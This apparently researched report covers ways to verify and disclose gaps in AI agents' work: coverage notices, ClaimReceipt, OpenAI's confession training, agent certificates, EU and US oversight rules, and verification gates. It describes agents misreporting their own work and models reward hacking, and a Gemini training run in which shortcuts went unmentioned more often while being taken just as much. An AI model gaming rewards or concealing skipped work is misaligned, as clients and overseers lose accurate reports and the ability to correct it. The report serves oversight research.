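*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. It is based on published material and letters to the developers, not on tests of how the agents behave, so some products may disclose more than their makers document.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing AI involvement by default. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, which here would be the law firm. Six agents present themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. ChatGPT Agent instead signs every web request, so a site can confirm where the request came from.

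Ten agents provide detailed records of their actions and reasoning, and another six summarize their reasoning without showing detailed tool calls. These displays are for the person running the agent, so the law firm's client would probably never see them. The Index does not cover whether an agent reports which parts of a given job went unchecked.

However, the Index shows how to disclose gaps well. Staufer and colleagues looked for the same eight kinds of safety information about every agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, while Manus had it in one. If each developer had chosen which facts to list, every product could have looked fully documented. The Index also uses "none found" when the researchers couldn't find information and "none" when they confirmed that a feature doesn't exist. A notice about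 an agent's work similarly needs to distinguish work that wasn't recorded from work that wasn't done.

### How to compute coverage

Coverage disclosure comes in three grades: none, a statement written by the agent, and a statement computed from records. The agent's own statement, such as "I skipped contracts 5, 8 and 9", is useful if it is true, but the agent has to notice the gap and choose to mention it. In Smyth and colleagues' study of file reviews, agents admitted to only about a fifth of their incomplete reviews.

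A computed disclosure doesn't depend on the agent's candor:

1. Before the agent starts, someone fixes the list of required items, in this case the ten contracts.
2. During the run, the harness records which contracts the agent opens, in a log that the agent cannot edit.
3. Afterwards, ordinary software compares the list with the log and writes the notice.

Coverage is then a simple fraction:

coverage = required items checked ÷ required items

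For the law firm, this is 7 ÷ 10, or 70%. The list must be fixed beforehand, because an agent that writes it at the end could include only the seven contracts it opened and report 7 ÷ 7, or 100%.

The result also depends on what counts as a check. The agent that compiled all 221 modules of a payments service but left 85 unopened had 100% coverage for compiling and about 62% for reading. At the law firm, the 70% refers to opening files, so it is only an upper limit on how much of the material the agent reviewed. Comparing the finished summary with the contracts is a separate check, and nobody has done it. The client should therefore receive these two lines:

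> The agent opened 7 of the 10 contracts and did not open contracts 5, 8 and 9. No one compared any of the summary's 10 sections with the contracts.

The recipient needs the contract numbers more than the percentage, because contract 8 might be worth more than the other nine together. If the firm had lost the log for contract 9, the notice would need to list that contract as unknown and give the coverage as 70 to 80%.

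Some work doesn't come with a list of items to check. If the client asks for "every risk in these contracts", nobody knows beforehand how many risks there are. The firm can still count the contracts the agent opened, but it learns little from that about the risks the agent missed.

### ClaimReceipt and the evidence a claim needs

*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) applies the idea of a fixed list to experiments on AI agents. A company that tests a new safeguard could run 100 trials and publish the 80 that look best. ClaimReceipt therefore checks separately whether the records are sufficient to recompute a claim and whether they cover every trial the company committed to run.

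The paper defines sufficient evidence as follows:

for all runs τ₁ and τ₂: if φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂), then c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Here φ(τ) is the evidence kept from run τ, and c(τ) is the true value of the claim for that run. If two runs could leave the same evidence while the claim is true of only one, the evidence can't settle the claim. The law firm's sent email can't settle "I reviewed all ten contracts", because the email would be the same whether the agent had opened seven or ten.

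Zhu and Chang tested ClaimReceipt in a simulated hotel market where agents negotiate over rooms and extras. One of the claims it can check is how much a buyer gained from a deal:

buyer surplus = V − p − o

The buyer's surplus is what the offer is worth to the buyer, minus the price and what the buyer would have gained by going elsewhere. If a package is worth $200 to the buyer, costs $150 and replaces an alternative worth $20, the surplus is $30. A transcript of the negotiation shows the price but not what the package or the alternative was worth to the buyer, so nobody can confirm the $30 from the transcript alone.

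The specification covers 12 claims and lists which of 13 groups of records each one needs. Eight claims concern a single deal. The other four concern the whole experiment:

- The sellers responded to their incentives as intended.
- The groups differed only in the feature under test.
- The result is stable when the experiment is repeated.
- The accounting is complete.

Neither a transcript with the outcome nor an ordinary signed receipt settles any of the 12 claims. A ClaimReceipt record of one deal settles six if an auditor can see its private data. The full set of records settles all 12, but Zhu and Chang chose those records to fit the claims. The results for the transcript and the ordinary receipt are more informative, because a signed transcript looks like strong evidence.

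### How a committed set makes omissions visible

Before the first run, the experimenter signs a manifest that lists every buyer, condition and planned run, and fixes the retry rules and the method of analysis. Each planned run gets a ticket and must end with a receipt, even if the negotiation fails, so a ticket without a receipt reveals an omission. A tamper-evident log alone can't do this because it doesn't show how many records there should have been.

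Zhu and Chang first ran the verifier on 1,392 records from six earlier sets of simulated deals. It agreed with all five verdicts that people had reached by hand, and it reproduced the figures for every deal. For the 792 records from experiments with language models, it started from the recorded offer, because a model may not write the same text again. In one of the five verdicts, people had rejected the attractive claim that a guardrail on sellers worked, because the sellers with the guardrail had used a different format for their offers, which made the comparison invalid.

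Five agreements are weak evidence of accuracy, and the researchers concede that a much cruder method could have produced the same five. The verifier also gave the expected result on all 11 faults they planted and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes, but they designed these tests themselves.

Zhu and Chang couldn't use the old records to test coverage because they had reconstructed the manifests after the runs, so they committed in advance to 30 new runs. Coverage passed when the verifier had all 30 receipts. When they withheld one, the other 29 still formed a valid signed chain, but the verifier returned "inconclusive coverage" and did not approve even a plain description of the results. When they withheld the buyers' private data instead, coverage still passed, but all eight claims about single deals became inconclusive.

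### When ClaimReceipt abstains

The verifier returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive" for each claim. Across the six old sets of deals, it returned 24 verdicts on the four claims about whole experiments: 11 passes, one invalid and 12 inconclusive. All 12 inconclusive verdicts concerned the sellers' incentives or the stability of the results. In ten of them, the test that the verdict required had never been declared for the experiment.

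In the other two sets, the evidence was too uncertain. For example, the guardrail's estimated effect in one set was 37.6, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the true effect could have been harmful, zero or very large. A claim that a policy caused an improvement must pass on all four points, and none of the six sets did. The verifier can approve such claims, since it passed two artificial data sets that the researchers built to show clear and stable effects.

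ClaimReceipt added only 0.021% to the model's running time and stored about 10 kilobytes per deal. Its main weakness is that whoever writes the manifest decides what belongs in it. If the law firm listed only seven contracts, the agent's coverage would be 100%. ClaimReceipt labels every pass `verified_only_within_committed_ingress` to disclose this limit, but the label would mean nothing to most clients. In the prototype, one operator also held all the keys. For client work, the obvious remedy is for the client to supply the list, because the client knows how many contracts it sent.

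### Training models to confess

Another approach is to train the model itself to disclose its shortcomings. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, an instruction from the system can request a second output, called a confession, with three parts:

- a list of every instruction and goal that the answer should have met
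- an assessment of whether the answer met each one
- any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls

During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never changes the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it. Willison (2026) quotes a follow-up in which OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in. They hypothesize that such training will produce maximally honest confessions.

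In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model didn't count reliably, but it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had counted correctly. In its confession, it marked that instruction as "did not comply" and noted that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

OpenAI's headline result is an average "false negative" rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI counts a false negative when the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. The rate is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model broke instructions in half of the cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its violations, but if it broke them in only a tenth, it failed to confess 44%. Readers therefore also need the violation rate to judge how far to trust a confession that reports no violations.

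A second experiment is more persuasive. OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool, and used the same judge for both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, and their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate over the same period, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that the judge will believe.

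Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. This makes deception less worrying, but the law firm could still receive a wrong report. An agent that has lost track of which contracts it opened may report that it skipped none, while a script that compares the log with the list of contracts would immediately find any it missed.

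The agent still writes the confession itself, and it lists the requirements only after finishing the work, so it may leave out one it overlooked. Training rewards complete lists, which should help but can't guarantee completeness. The confession goes to whoever requested it, so the law firm could read it and never pass it on. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behavior but do not prevent it.

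### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Training can also reduce disclosure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In one small training run, not part of any production model, penalizing shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model mentioned its shortcuts less but didn't take fewer of them. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

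These percentages understate the change if the model also hacked more often. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, the unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. The mentioned ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801, so the 61% drop in hacking-related words does not imply a 61% drop in openly discussed hacks.

In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes the penalty a likely cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in other models.

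The effect may not appear every time. OpenAI found that in some of its training, grading models could read the reasoning of the models they scored, and it presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis. Letting a grader see the reasoning may do less harm than penalizing particular admissions in it, but the two companies' runs differed in too many ways to test this.

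Google's result and OpenAI's confessions both fit a simple explanation, that a model learns to mention its shortcuts when doing so raises its reward and to omit them when mentioning them lowers its reward. Google measured private reasoning, not reports to users, so its result does not show that a model would hide gaps from a client. But a model could plausibly learn to omit shortcuts from final reports too. If a grader gives a lower score to a report that contains "I did not open contracts 5, 8 and 9", the model could improve its score by reading the contracts or, with much less work, by deleting the sentence.

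A computed notice mostly avoids this problem, because ordinary software writes it and training the model can't change its wording. A model could still learn to open every file without using the contents. The notice would then correctly list ten contracts as opened, and the client would have to rely on its second line to learn that nobody had compared the summary with the contracts.

### Whether recipients would use the notice

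None of these studies measured whether recipients read a coverage notice or act on it. The nearest evidence comes from Zhu and Chang, who tested whether a language model could read their specification and predict the verifier's verdicts on 11 faults. The model got three right. They treat the result as exploratory because they had planned a different version of the test, which failed when the model ran out of space before it answered. They also can't tell whether the specification was ambiguous or the model read it badly. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a client would understand a technical receipt, and to write the notice in plain words.

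Experience with permission prompts suggests that people would also stop reading notices that arrive too often. A coverage notice has the advantage of coming only once per job and naming the contracts to ask about. It would be better for the firm to send the notice after every job and put any gaps at the top of the email, above the summary. Sending it only when coverage is below 100% would make it more noticeable, but a client who received no notice couldn't tell whether the agent had opened every contract or the software that writes the notices had failed.

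A simple experiment could test this. Researchers could give two groups of clients the same incomplete summary, add the two-line notice for only one group, and count how many clients in each group ask about contracts 5, 8 and 9 before relying on the summary.

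## Certificates for whole agents and the companies that run them

Unlike a coverage notice, which describes one job, a certificate covers an agent, or the company that runs it, for months at a time. Customers may rely on it instead of checking each job. If the company that built the agent also issued the certificate, the problem of self-certification returns, this time with a company certifying its own agent.

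### Who does the assessing

Assessing an agent means checking whether it meets specified requirements. In self-assessment, the company that sells the agent does the checking. The company can inspect the whole product, but it loses sales if the agent fails.

A customer can also do the assessment. The law firm could run the agent on old contracts that its lawyers have already summarized and compare the results. Customers have good reason to look for faults, especially if they are liable for them. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a trial in which an agent screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank for money laundering. The agent missed two matches with a UN sanctions list, and a simulated test traced the problem to a setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the agent's vendor, would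 be liable for a missed match. But customers usually can't see inside the product, and each one has to repeat the assessment.

An independent body can assess the agent once for everyone. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a US government report, cites a definition of certification that requires an independent body to state that a system has met "pre-established criteria", so a vendor could not certify its own agent. The report considers it impractical to require certification for all AI systems, and notes a concern that mandatory certification before release would favor large, established companies. The assessor is also rarely fully independent, because the company being assessed often chooses and pays it.

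### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses in eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, and AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. A provider must show that such a system meets the requirements before selling it. In some cases the provider needs an assessment from a notified body, an organization that a national authority has designated to do this work.

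The table takes its assessment rules from the European Commission's *Article 43* and its dates from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider has applied only part of them | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
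| The other seven areas in Annex III, including employment and education | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which may be a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission's page still shows the pre-amendment wording, but the amending regulation confirms that biometrics is the only Annex III area that currently involves notified bodies. The provider of an agent that ranks job applicants can therefore assess it without an outside body. The law firm's contract agent is probably not high-risk, so the Act would not require even a self-assessment.

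Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of a self-assessment, in which the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements and checks its design and development process. In the other procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, then monitors the quality system. The provider may choose any notified body, but a public authority takes this role for biometric systems meant for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions.

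Self-assessment may not be permanent, because the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products covered by EU safety laws a year later. The EU postponed both because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. It also moved machinery out of Section A, so the requirements for AI in machines will come through the machinery rules.

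The dates matter less for products already on sale. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without a new assessment as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies update agents often, so how long they can rely on this rule will depend largely on whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. A similar question arises for systems that have been assessed, because a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

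### Outside auditors for six US companies

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

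- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord had no dates, but on December 3 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to deadlines. The deadlines in the table come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

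| Commitment | Deadline | What the public will learn, so far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Nothing specified |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Nothing specified |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | The roadmap and timeline |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | Nothing specified |
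| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Nothing specified |

Accounts of the auditor's job differ. In Mascellino's summary, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that auditors will assess whether the AI systems themselves work as their designers intended. According to the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor is to "monitor model safety". These could be very different jobs, since an auditor of controls might confirm that an alarm goes off when a model leaves its test environment without examining how often the model tries to leave.

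The deadline for hiring auditors also comes a month before the deadline for minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor may start work with no agreed criteria. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but until those exist, each auditor might apply a different test.

None of the reported terms requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so unless a company chooses to, the public will have to rely on the company's own account of them. Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This slightly understates the plan for outside auditors, which goes further than the EU's rules for most Annex III systems.

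### A certificate for one version of an agent

The US auditors will look at AI developers and their models. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate for a particular agent in a particular job. Their Trust Certificate contains six things:

C = ⟨E, S, R, V, t, sig⟩

E describes what the agent may do, S is the set of test scenarios, R is the results, V is the verdict, t is the time of certification and sig is a digital signature. For an agent that looks for money laundering, E might allow it to flag suspicious transactions but not approve loans, and might forbid it from telling customers that it has reported them.

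A judge model marks each scenario as passed or failed, and the share of passes determines the verdict:

- "Approved" requires at least 95%, and the agent may go into use.
- "Conditional" covers scores from 80% up to 95%, and a person with the right authority must approve the agent first.
- "Rejected" means a score below 80%, and a gate blocks the agent.

The formula counts every scenario equally, so if five of 100 scenarios tested whether the agent kept its reports secret from customers, the agent could fail all five and still be approved.

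The signature ties the certificate to the agent's code, its model version and the version of the industry rules used in testing. Changing any of them invalidates the certificate, which also expires after a set time. None of the paper's four formal requirements for a certificate restricts who can sign it, so a vendor could apparently certify its own agent.

In the pilot, Tuan and Sanyal tested ways to write the scenarios by varying the information they gave to language models. The fullest version was an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. The models wrote 60 sets of 30 scenarios for banking, insurance, healthcare and financial technology in the United States and Vietnam. Judge models then assessed how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered and how many of 25 planted faults they exposed.

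| What the model received | Legal requirements covered | Faults detected when the agent ran |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
| The same, plus invented users and types of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| The same role and industry, plus loose text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The same role and industry, plus the structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology covered significantly more requirements than the invented users did, and the researchers found the same pattern with two other models. The ontology's lead over the other two methods could be chance. It detected the smallest share of faults, but 25 faults are too few to show that it is worse at detecting them.

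Tuan and Sanyal's design requires scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable rules, about twice what the best method achieved. Larger sets of scenarios would probably cover more, and the researchers withheld 30% of the ontology's rules to make the test fair. Still, the pilot does not show that the certificate works. The software that would run the scenarios and the gate that would block rejected agents have only been proposed.

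*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a similar certificate that hospitals, ports and insurers could check by computer. Its conditional approval is more useful because the conditions still apply after launch. For example, a person might have to keep the power to veto the agent's decisions. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that certification should also be specific to a task, so an agent certified to compare products would need separate approval to pay for them.

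### Certisyn's proposal for certifying companies

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes certificates for organizations that use AI. Hillier works for Certisyn, a company in Utah. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, like Krausz's receipt. Version 02, from August 2026, is an individual submission with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expires on February 13, 2027 unless Hillier updates it.

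Under the draft, an "issuing partner" examines eight areas of a company's governance, such as its list of AI systems, its access controls, its logs and its response to incidents. Each area receives one of three levels:

- "Documented" means that written policies and basic records exist, with evidence from at least three months.
- "Operational" means that the company uses its controls in practice, with evidence from at least six months.
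- "Adversarial-ready" means that the controls withstand attacks and failures, with evidence from at least twelve months.

The overall result is normally the lowest of the eight levels, so excellent logs can't make up for poor access controls. Certificates go into a public registry, and the issuing partner can revoke one if, for example, the company hid an incident.

Hillier's rules on independence are stricter than anything in Tuan and Sanyal's design. The issuing partner may not supply, install or operate the AI systems it assesses, and it must disclose and manage conflicts of interest. But a "protocol operator", presumably Certisyn, chooses the issuing partners. According to the draft, the same claims and evidence will always produce the same certificate, but the scoring method is left out, so an outsider could not recompute the result from the draft alone.

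The draft explicitly does not address whether the AI systems are correct or safe. The law firm could earn the top level in all eight areas and still have an agent that skips three of ten contracts and claims to have read them all.

### What a certificate says about the next output

Suppose an agent passes 95% of its scenarios and would succeed equally often in real work. It would fail about 50 of 1,000 jobs. Every client would receive the same certificate whether their job succeeded or failed, so by Zhu and Chang's standard for evidence, the certificate can't settle whether a particular job went well.

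Even the failure rate is uncertain. Zhou's formula for matching replays applies to passed tests too. If an agent passes all 30 scenarios in a set the size of those in the pilot, the upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So 30 perfect results are compatible with a failure rate of more than 9%. The formula also requires a random sample of real work, and scenarios that a language model writes from a rulebook are not one. NTIA's report quotes a public comment that raised a similar objection, that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves in particular contexts.

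An agent's behavior can also change while its certificate remains valid. Tuan and Sanyal's signature covers the code, the model and the rules, but not the documents the agent reads or the outside services it calls. If the firm's document store began returning only the first page of each contract, the agent's summaries would get worse, but its certificate would still be valid.

### What continuous checking would add

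Continuous checking would have to confirm, each time the agent starts, that it is the version named in the certificate, and then check what the agent does. Tuan and Sanyal describe a monitor that tests every safety rule after each event. If the agent has broken a rule, the monitor pauses it, reverses the action or alerts a person. If the evidence is inconclusive, the monitor adds one to a counter.

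One of the paper's own rules shows why this is harder than it looks. It requires an agent that sees a transaction above $10,000 to file a report "eventually". Because the rule has no deadline, the monitor could never establish a violation. The counter would keep rising, but that helps only if someone has set a limit.

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes certificates for selected actions instead of whole agents. The agent must supply a cryptographic proof that such an action meets a formally stated condition before anyone accepts the action. At the law firm, the condition for sending the email could be that the log contains all ten contracts. The proof would be evidence about the job the client is paying for, but it could cover only conditions that someone can state formally.

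For everything else, an independent assessor could regularly check a random sample of finished jobs against their sources. A rising failure rate should suspend the certificate without waiting for its expiry date, which would keep its claim about the agent up to date. But if the assessor sampled 5% of the firm's jobs, any given client's summary would have a 95% chance of going unchecked.

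## Which combinations of refusal, disclosure and enforcement exist

The law firm's client would want three things: an agent that cannot approve its own work, a notice of which parts nobody checked, and a control that stops bad work from being delivered. Many systems provide one of these. A few come close to providing all three, but only for narrow kinds of work.

### Fourteen systems compared

The grades in the table are based on what each system's makers have published. "Outside scope" means the system judges single actions or keeps records, so it doesn't issue a verdict on finished work, which is where a disclosure would appear. "Not stated" means the documentation doesn't address the question. A check counts as blocking only if something outside the checker has to follow its result. "Working code" includes research prototypes.

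| System | Refusal of self-approval | Coverage disclosure | Enforcement | What it judges | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Absent | Outside scope | Blocking | Tool calls | Working code |
| Agent-C | Absent | Outside scope | Blocking | Tool calls and their order | Working code |
| Policies on Paths | Absent | Outside scope | Blocking | Steps by one or more agents | Paper only |
| AgentCore Policy | Absent | Outside scope | Blocking | Tool calls through Amazon's gateway | Product |
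| Google's semantic governance policies | Absent | Outside scope | Blocking | Proposed tool calls | Product, in preview |
| Agent Control Specification | Left to the customer | Left to the customer | Blocking | Eight points in a run | Working code, in beta |
| Sello | Absent | Outside scope | Recorded | Requests to outside services | Working code |
| OpenAI's confessions | Absent | Written by the agent | Recorded | One answer | Working code |
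| Sauron | Advised | Partly computed | Recorded | Recorded runs | Working code |
| ClaimReceipt | Enforced against the tested agents | Computed | Advised | Experiments on agents | Working code |
| prism-verify | Advised | Not stated | Advised | Code, tool calls and citations | Working code |
| The May 2026 verification gate | Enforced | Not stated | Blocking | Claims that a task is done | Working code, not public |
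| Proof-Carrying Message (PCM) | Enforced | Computed for the claims in a message | Blocking | Four kinds of claim | Working code |
| Krausz's receipt | Not stated | Optional, computed for the sources behind one claim | Blocking | One factual claim before an action | Draft with working code |

Blocking without refusal is the most common combination. AgentSpec, Agent-C, Policies on Paths and the Amazon and Google gates can all stop a forbidden email, but they don't stop the agent from announcing that it has finished. Developers keep building such tools. *Governed tools and human review*, a guide to a package for the programming language R, shows how to cap a tool at five calls and describes the limits as "enforced, not advisory". These tools are probably popular partly because applying a rule to a tool call requires only the call and some context, while judging finished work requires a definition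 of "finished".

The May 2026 verification gate combines refusal with blocking, but its description doesn't mention disclosure. ClaimReceipt provides disclosure by computing what is missing from an experiment, but it can't stop anyone from publishing the result. OpenAI's confessions also disclose gaps, but the model writes the confessions itself.

PCM has all three properties for the claims in a message, but an agent that never mentions contract 8 gives it nothing to check.

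### What the closest candidates lack

The program prism-verify relies on the harness that calls it to enforce its verdicts. According to MCP Tool Shop's reference page, the `--gate` option turns the verdict into an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends: 0 for accept, 10 for revise, 20 for refuse and 30 for escalate. The harness must then stop on the right codes. The signing key is also still a weak point, because under the instructions in MCP Tool Shop's *Getting started*, the user saves it in a file in the home directory. The documentation doesn't describe any statement of what the review left out. Adding one would be fairly easy, because at least three separate reviews examine each piece of work and the program could list what each one covered.

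The verification gate described in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* does not include a notice to the recipient. The paper has a table of the claims it does and does not make, which is good disclosure about the study but not about any individual job. It also reports that task-level coverage is "not computable", so the share of all tasks that went through the gate is unknown. Yet the system already stores most of what a notice would need, including each task's success criteria, open questions and evidence.

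ClaimReceipt has not been used on a live job and has no independent keyholders. Zhu and Chang also concede that no receipt system can detect a transaction that someone withholds from it.

Sauron cannot hold work back. It marks a verdict when evidence is missing, which is a partial disclosure, but the mark goes to whoever runs the grader. The design could work before delivery, since the final response, the files and the record of the run all exist by then. In the tests by Sanayei and colleagues, grading 100 jobs with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $297.69, or about $3 each. Grading ten jobs one at a time took 17 minutes, or under two minutes each. A law firm could easily spend that much time and money checking a client summary.

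Krausz's draft gives the verifier and the party that relies on it separate names but does not require them to be separate organizations, so an agent's operator could also run the verifier. A receipt can state how many sources the verifier considered and how many it "pinned" by including a hash of their content in the receipt. These counts are optional, but where a receipt includes them, the draft treats partial pinning as honest and hiding it as a fault. Partial pinning does not by itself make the gate halt, so a receipt can disclose that its evidence is incomplete and still authorize the action.

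### Three further candidates

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a design in which ordinary software enforces every verdict on an agent's work. Each level of a task has its own verifier. One checks single steps, another checks how intermediate results fit together, and a third compares the final answer with the request. If a verifier rejects the work too often, the system abstains and reports which level was at fault. The output also includes the evidence the verifiers inspected.

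Afoud and Wu's system combines enforced refusal with blocking and some disclosure. It doesn't list what the checks on an accepted answer left out, and the pilot omits the verifier for intermediate results. The pilot had only 47 runs, in which a small model with 8 billion parameters tried five questions that each require four linked facts. Without verification, the agent answered in none of ten runs and kept going until it hit a limit. One version with verification answered in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the checks from that of simple loop controls, such as preventing an agent from repeating an action.

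*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for agents with a similar gate. The program logs the agent's claim that it has finished but never reads that claim when deciding whether to stop. A checker that the agent cannot edit makes the decision. The system also labels outside evidence that its source can't prove, and keeps that evidence from affecting what the system learns. The label marks weak evidence but doesn't show which parts of a job went unchecked.

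PromptRunnerSDK, a package for running coding agents, may be the closest match in ordinary software. It checks the agent's work against a written contract and reports failed checks separately from checks that could not run. According to its *Verification And Repair*, a check that can't run stops the work but doesn't count as the agent's failure. The verifier also stores some contract clauses that it never evaluates, according to *PromptRunner.Verifier*. A separate command finds these clauses, so a team can learn that a rule it wrote has never had any effect.

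These reports reach the developer, who would have to pass them on to a client. The refusal can also be weak, because the documentation allows a check to use a program the agent was supposed to create, so an agent can have some control over its own approval.

### Why some combinations are rare

Disclosing gaps in an agent's work is useful to the client only if the system sometimes lets incomplete work through. Suppose a gate stops an agent from emailing a client its summary of ten contracts until it has opened all ten. If the agent opens only seven, the gate holds the email, and the client receives neither the summary nor the notice that three contracts were not opened. If the agent opens all ten, the client receives the summary, but there is no gap of this kind to disclose.

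Most of the gates that come closest to combining refusal, disclosure and enforcement have no option to release work with its gaps stated. Krausz's gate returns "act" or "halt", VReAct returns an answer or an abstention, and the verification gate does not turn a worker's report of partial completion into a completion claim. Adding the option would also require a rule about who may choose it. The "warn" verdict in Microsoft's specification and the "escalate" verdict in prism-verify could serve as starting points. The software would be simple, so the difficulty is mainly in the design.

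Other rare combinations have different explanations:

- **Computed disclosure alone.** No system in the table simply attaches a list of unopened files to an agent's report. This is easy to build when someone supplies the list in advance, and Smyth and colleagues' file-review study computed which files agents had read. The idea seems commercially untried rather than difficult. A vendor may also fear that reports which admit gaps will look worse than a competitor's reports.
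- **Agent-written disclosure with blocking.** A gate could refuse any report without a section on unfinished work. It would be of little use alone, because the agent could write "none", but software could compare that answer with the log.
- **Enforced refusal with only a recorded verdict.** This is useful for a trial period. The team behind the verification gate ran its second checker this way and learned that the checker would have blocked far too much good work.
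- **All three for open-ended work.** This is hard, because a request such as "every risk" comes with no list for software to check against.

Too much blocking also causes problems. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent harnesses, describes the open problem of distinguishing small, repairable errors from the collapse of a whole task without interrupting the agent too often. A third outcome would help, because work with a small gap could go to the client with a warning while work with a serious gap stayed blocked.

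### The ten-contract job with existing parts

The law firm could try to build all three properties from designs that already exist:

1. The client signs a list of the ten contracts before the agent starts, like ClaimReceipt's manifest.
2. A gateway logs every file that it gives the agent. Only the gateway holds the password to the document store, so the agent can't read a file without leaving a record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) uses the same principle to argue that its record of an agent's actions is complete.
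3. Ordinary software compares the list with the log.
4. A model from another family compares each section of the summary with its contract, as prism-verify's choice of checker suggests.
5. A read-only gate decides whether the work is finished.
6. If it is, the email tool receives a pass for that exact email, which it can use once. *ZeroGate* (2026) studies passes of this kind.
7. The client receives the summary, a coverage notice and a signed receipt.

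On the first attempt, the agent opens seven contracts and claims to have reviewed ten. The comparison shows 7 of 10, so the gate sends the agent back to work. On the second attempt, it opens all ten. The checking model approves eight sections but becomes unavailable before checking the sections on contracts 4 and 6.

The parts don't work together at this point. The most basic problem is that prism-verify accepts code, tool calls and citations, and it checks citations against catalogs of academic papers, which don't include the firm's private contracts. Sauron fits better because the firm could give it one criterion for each section.

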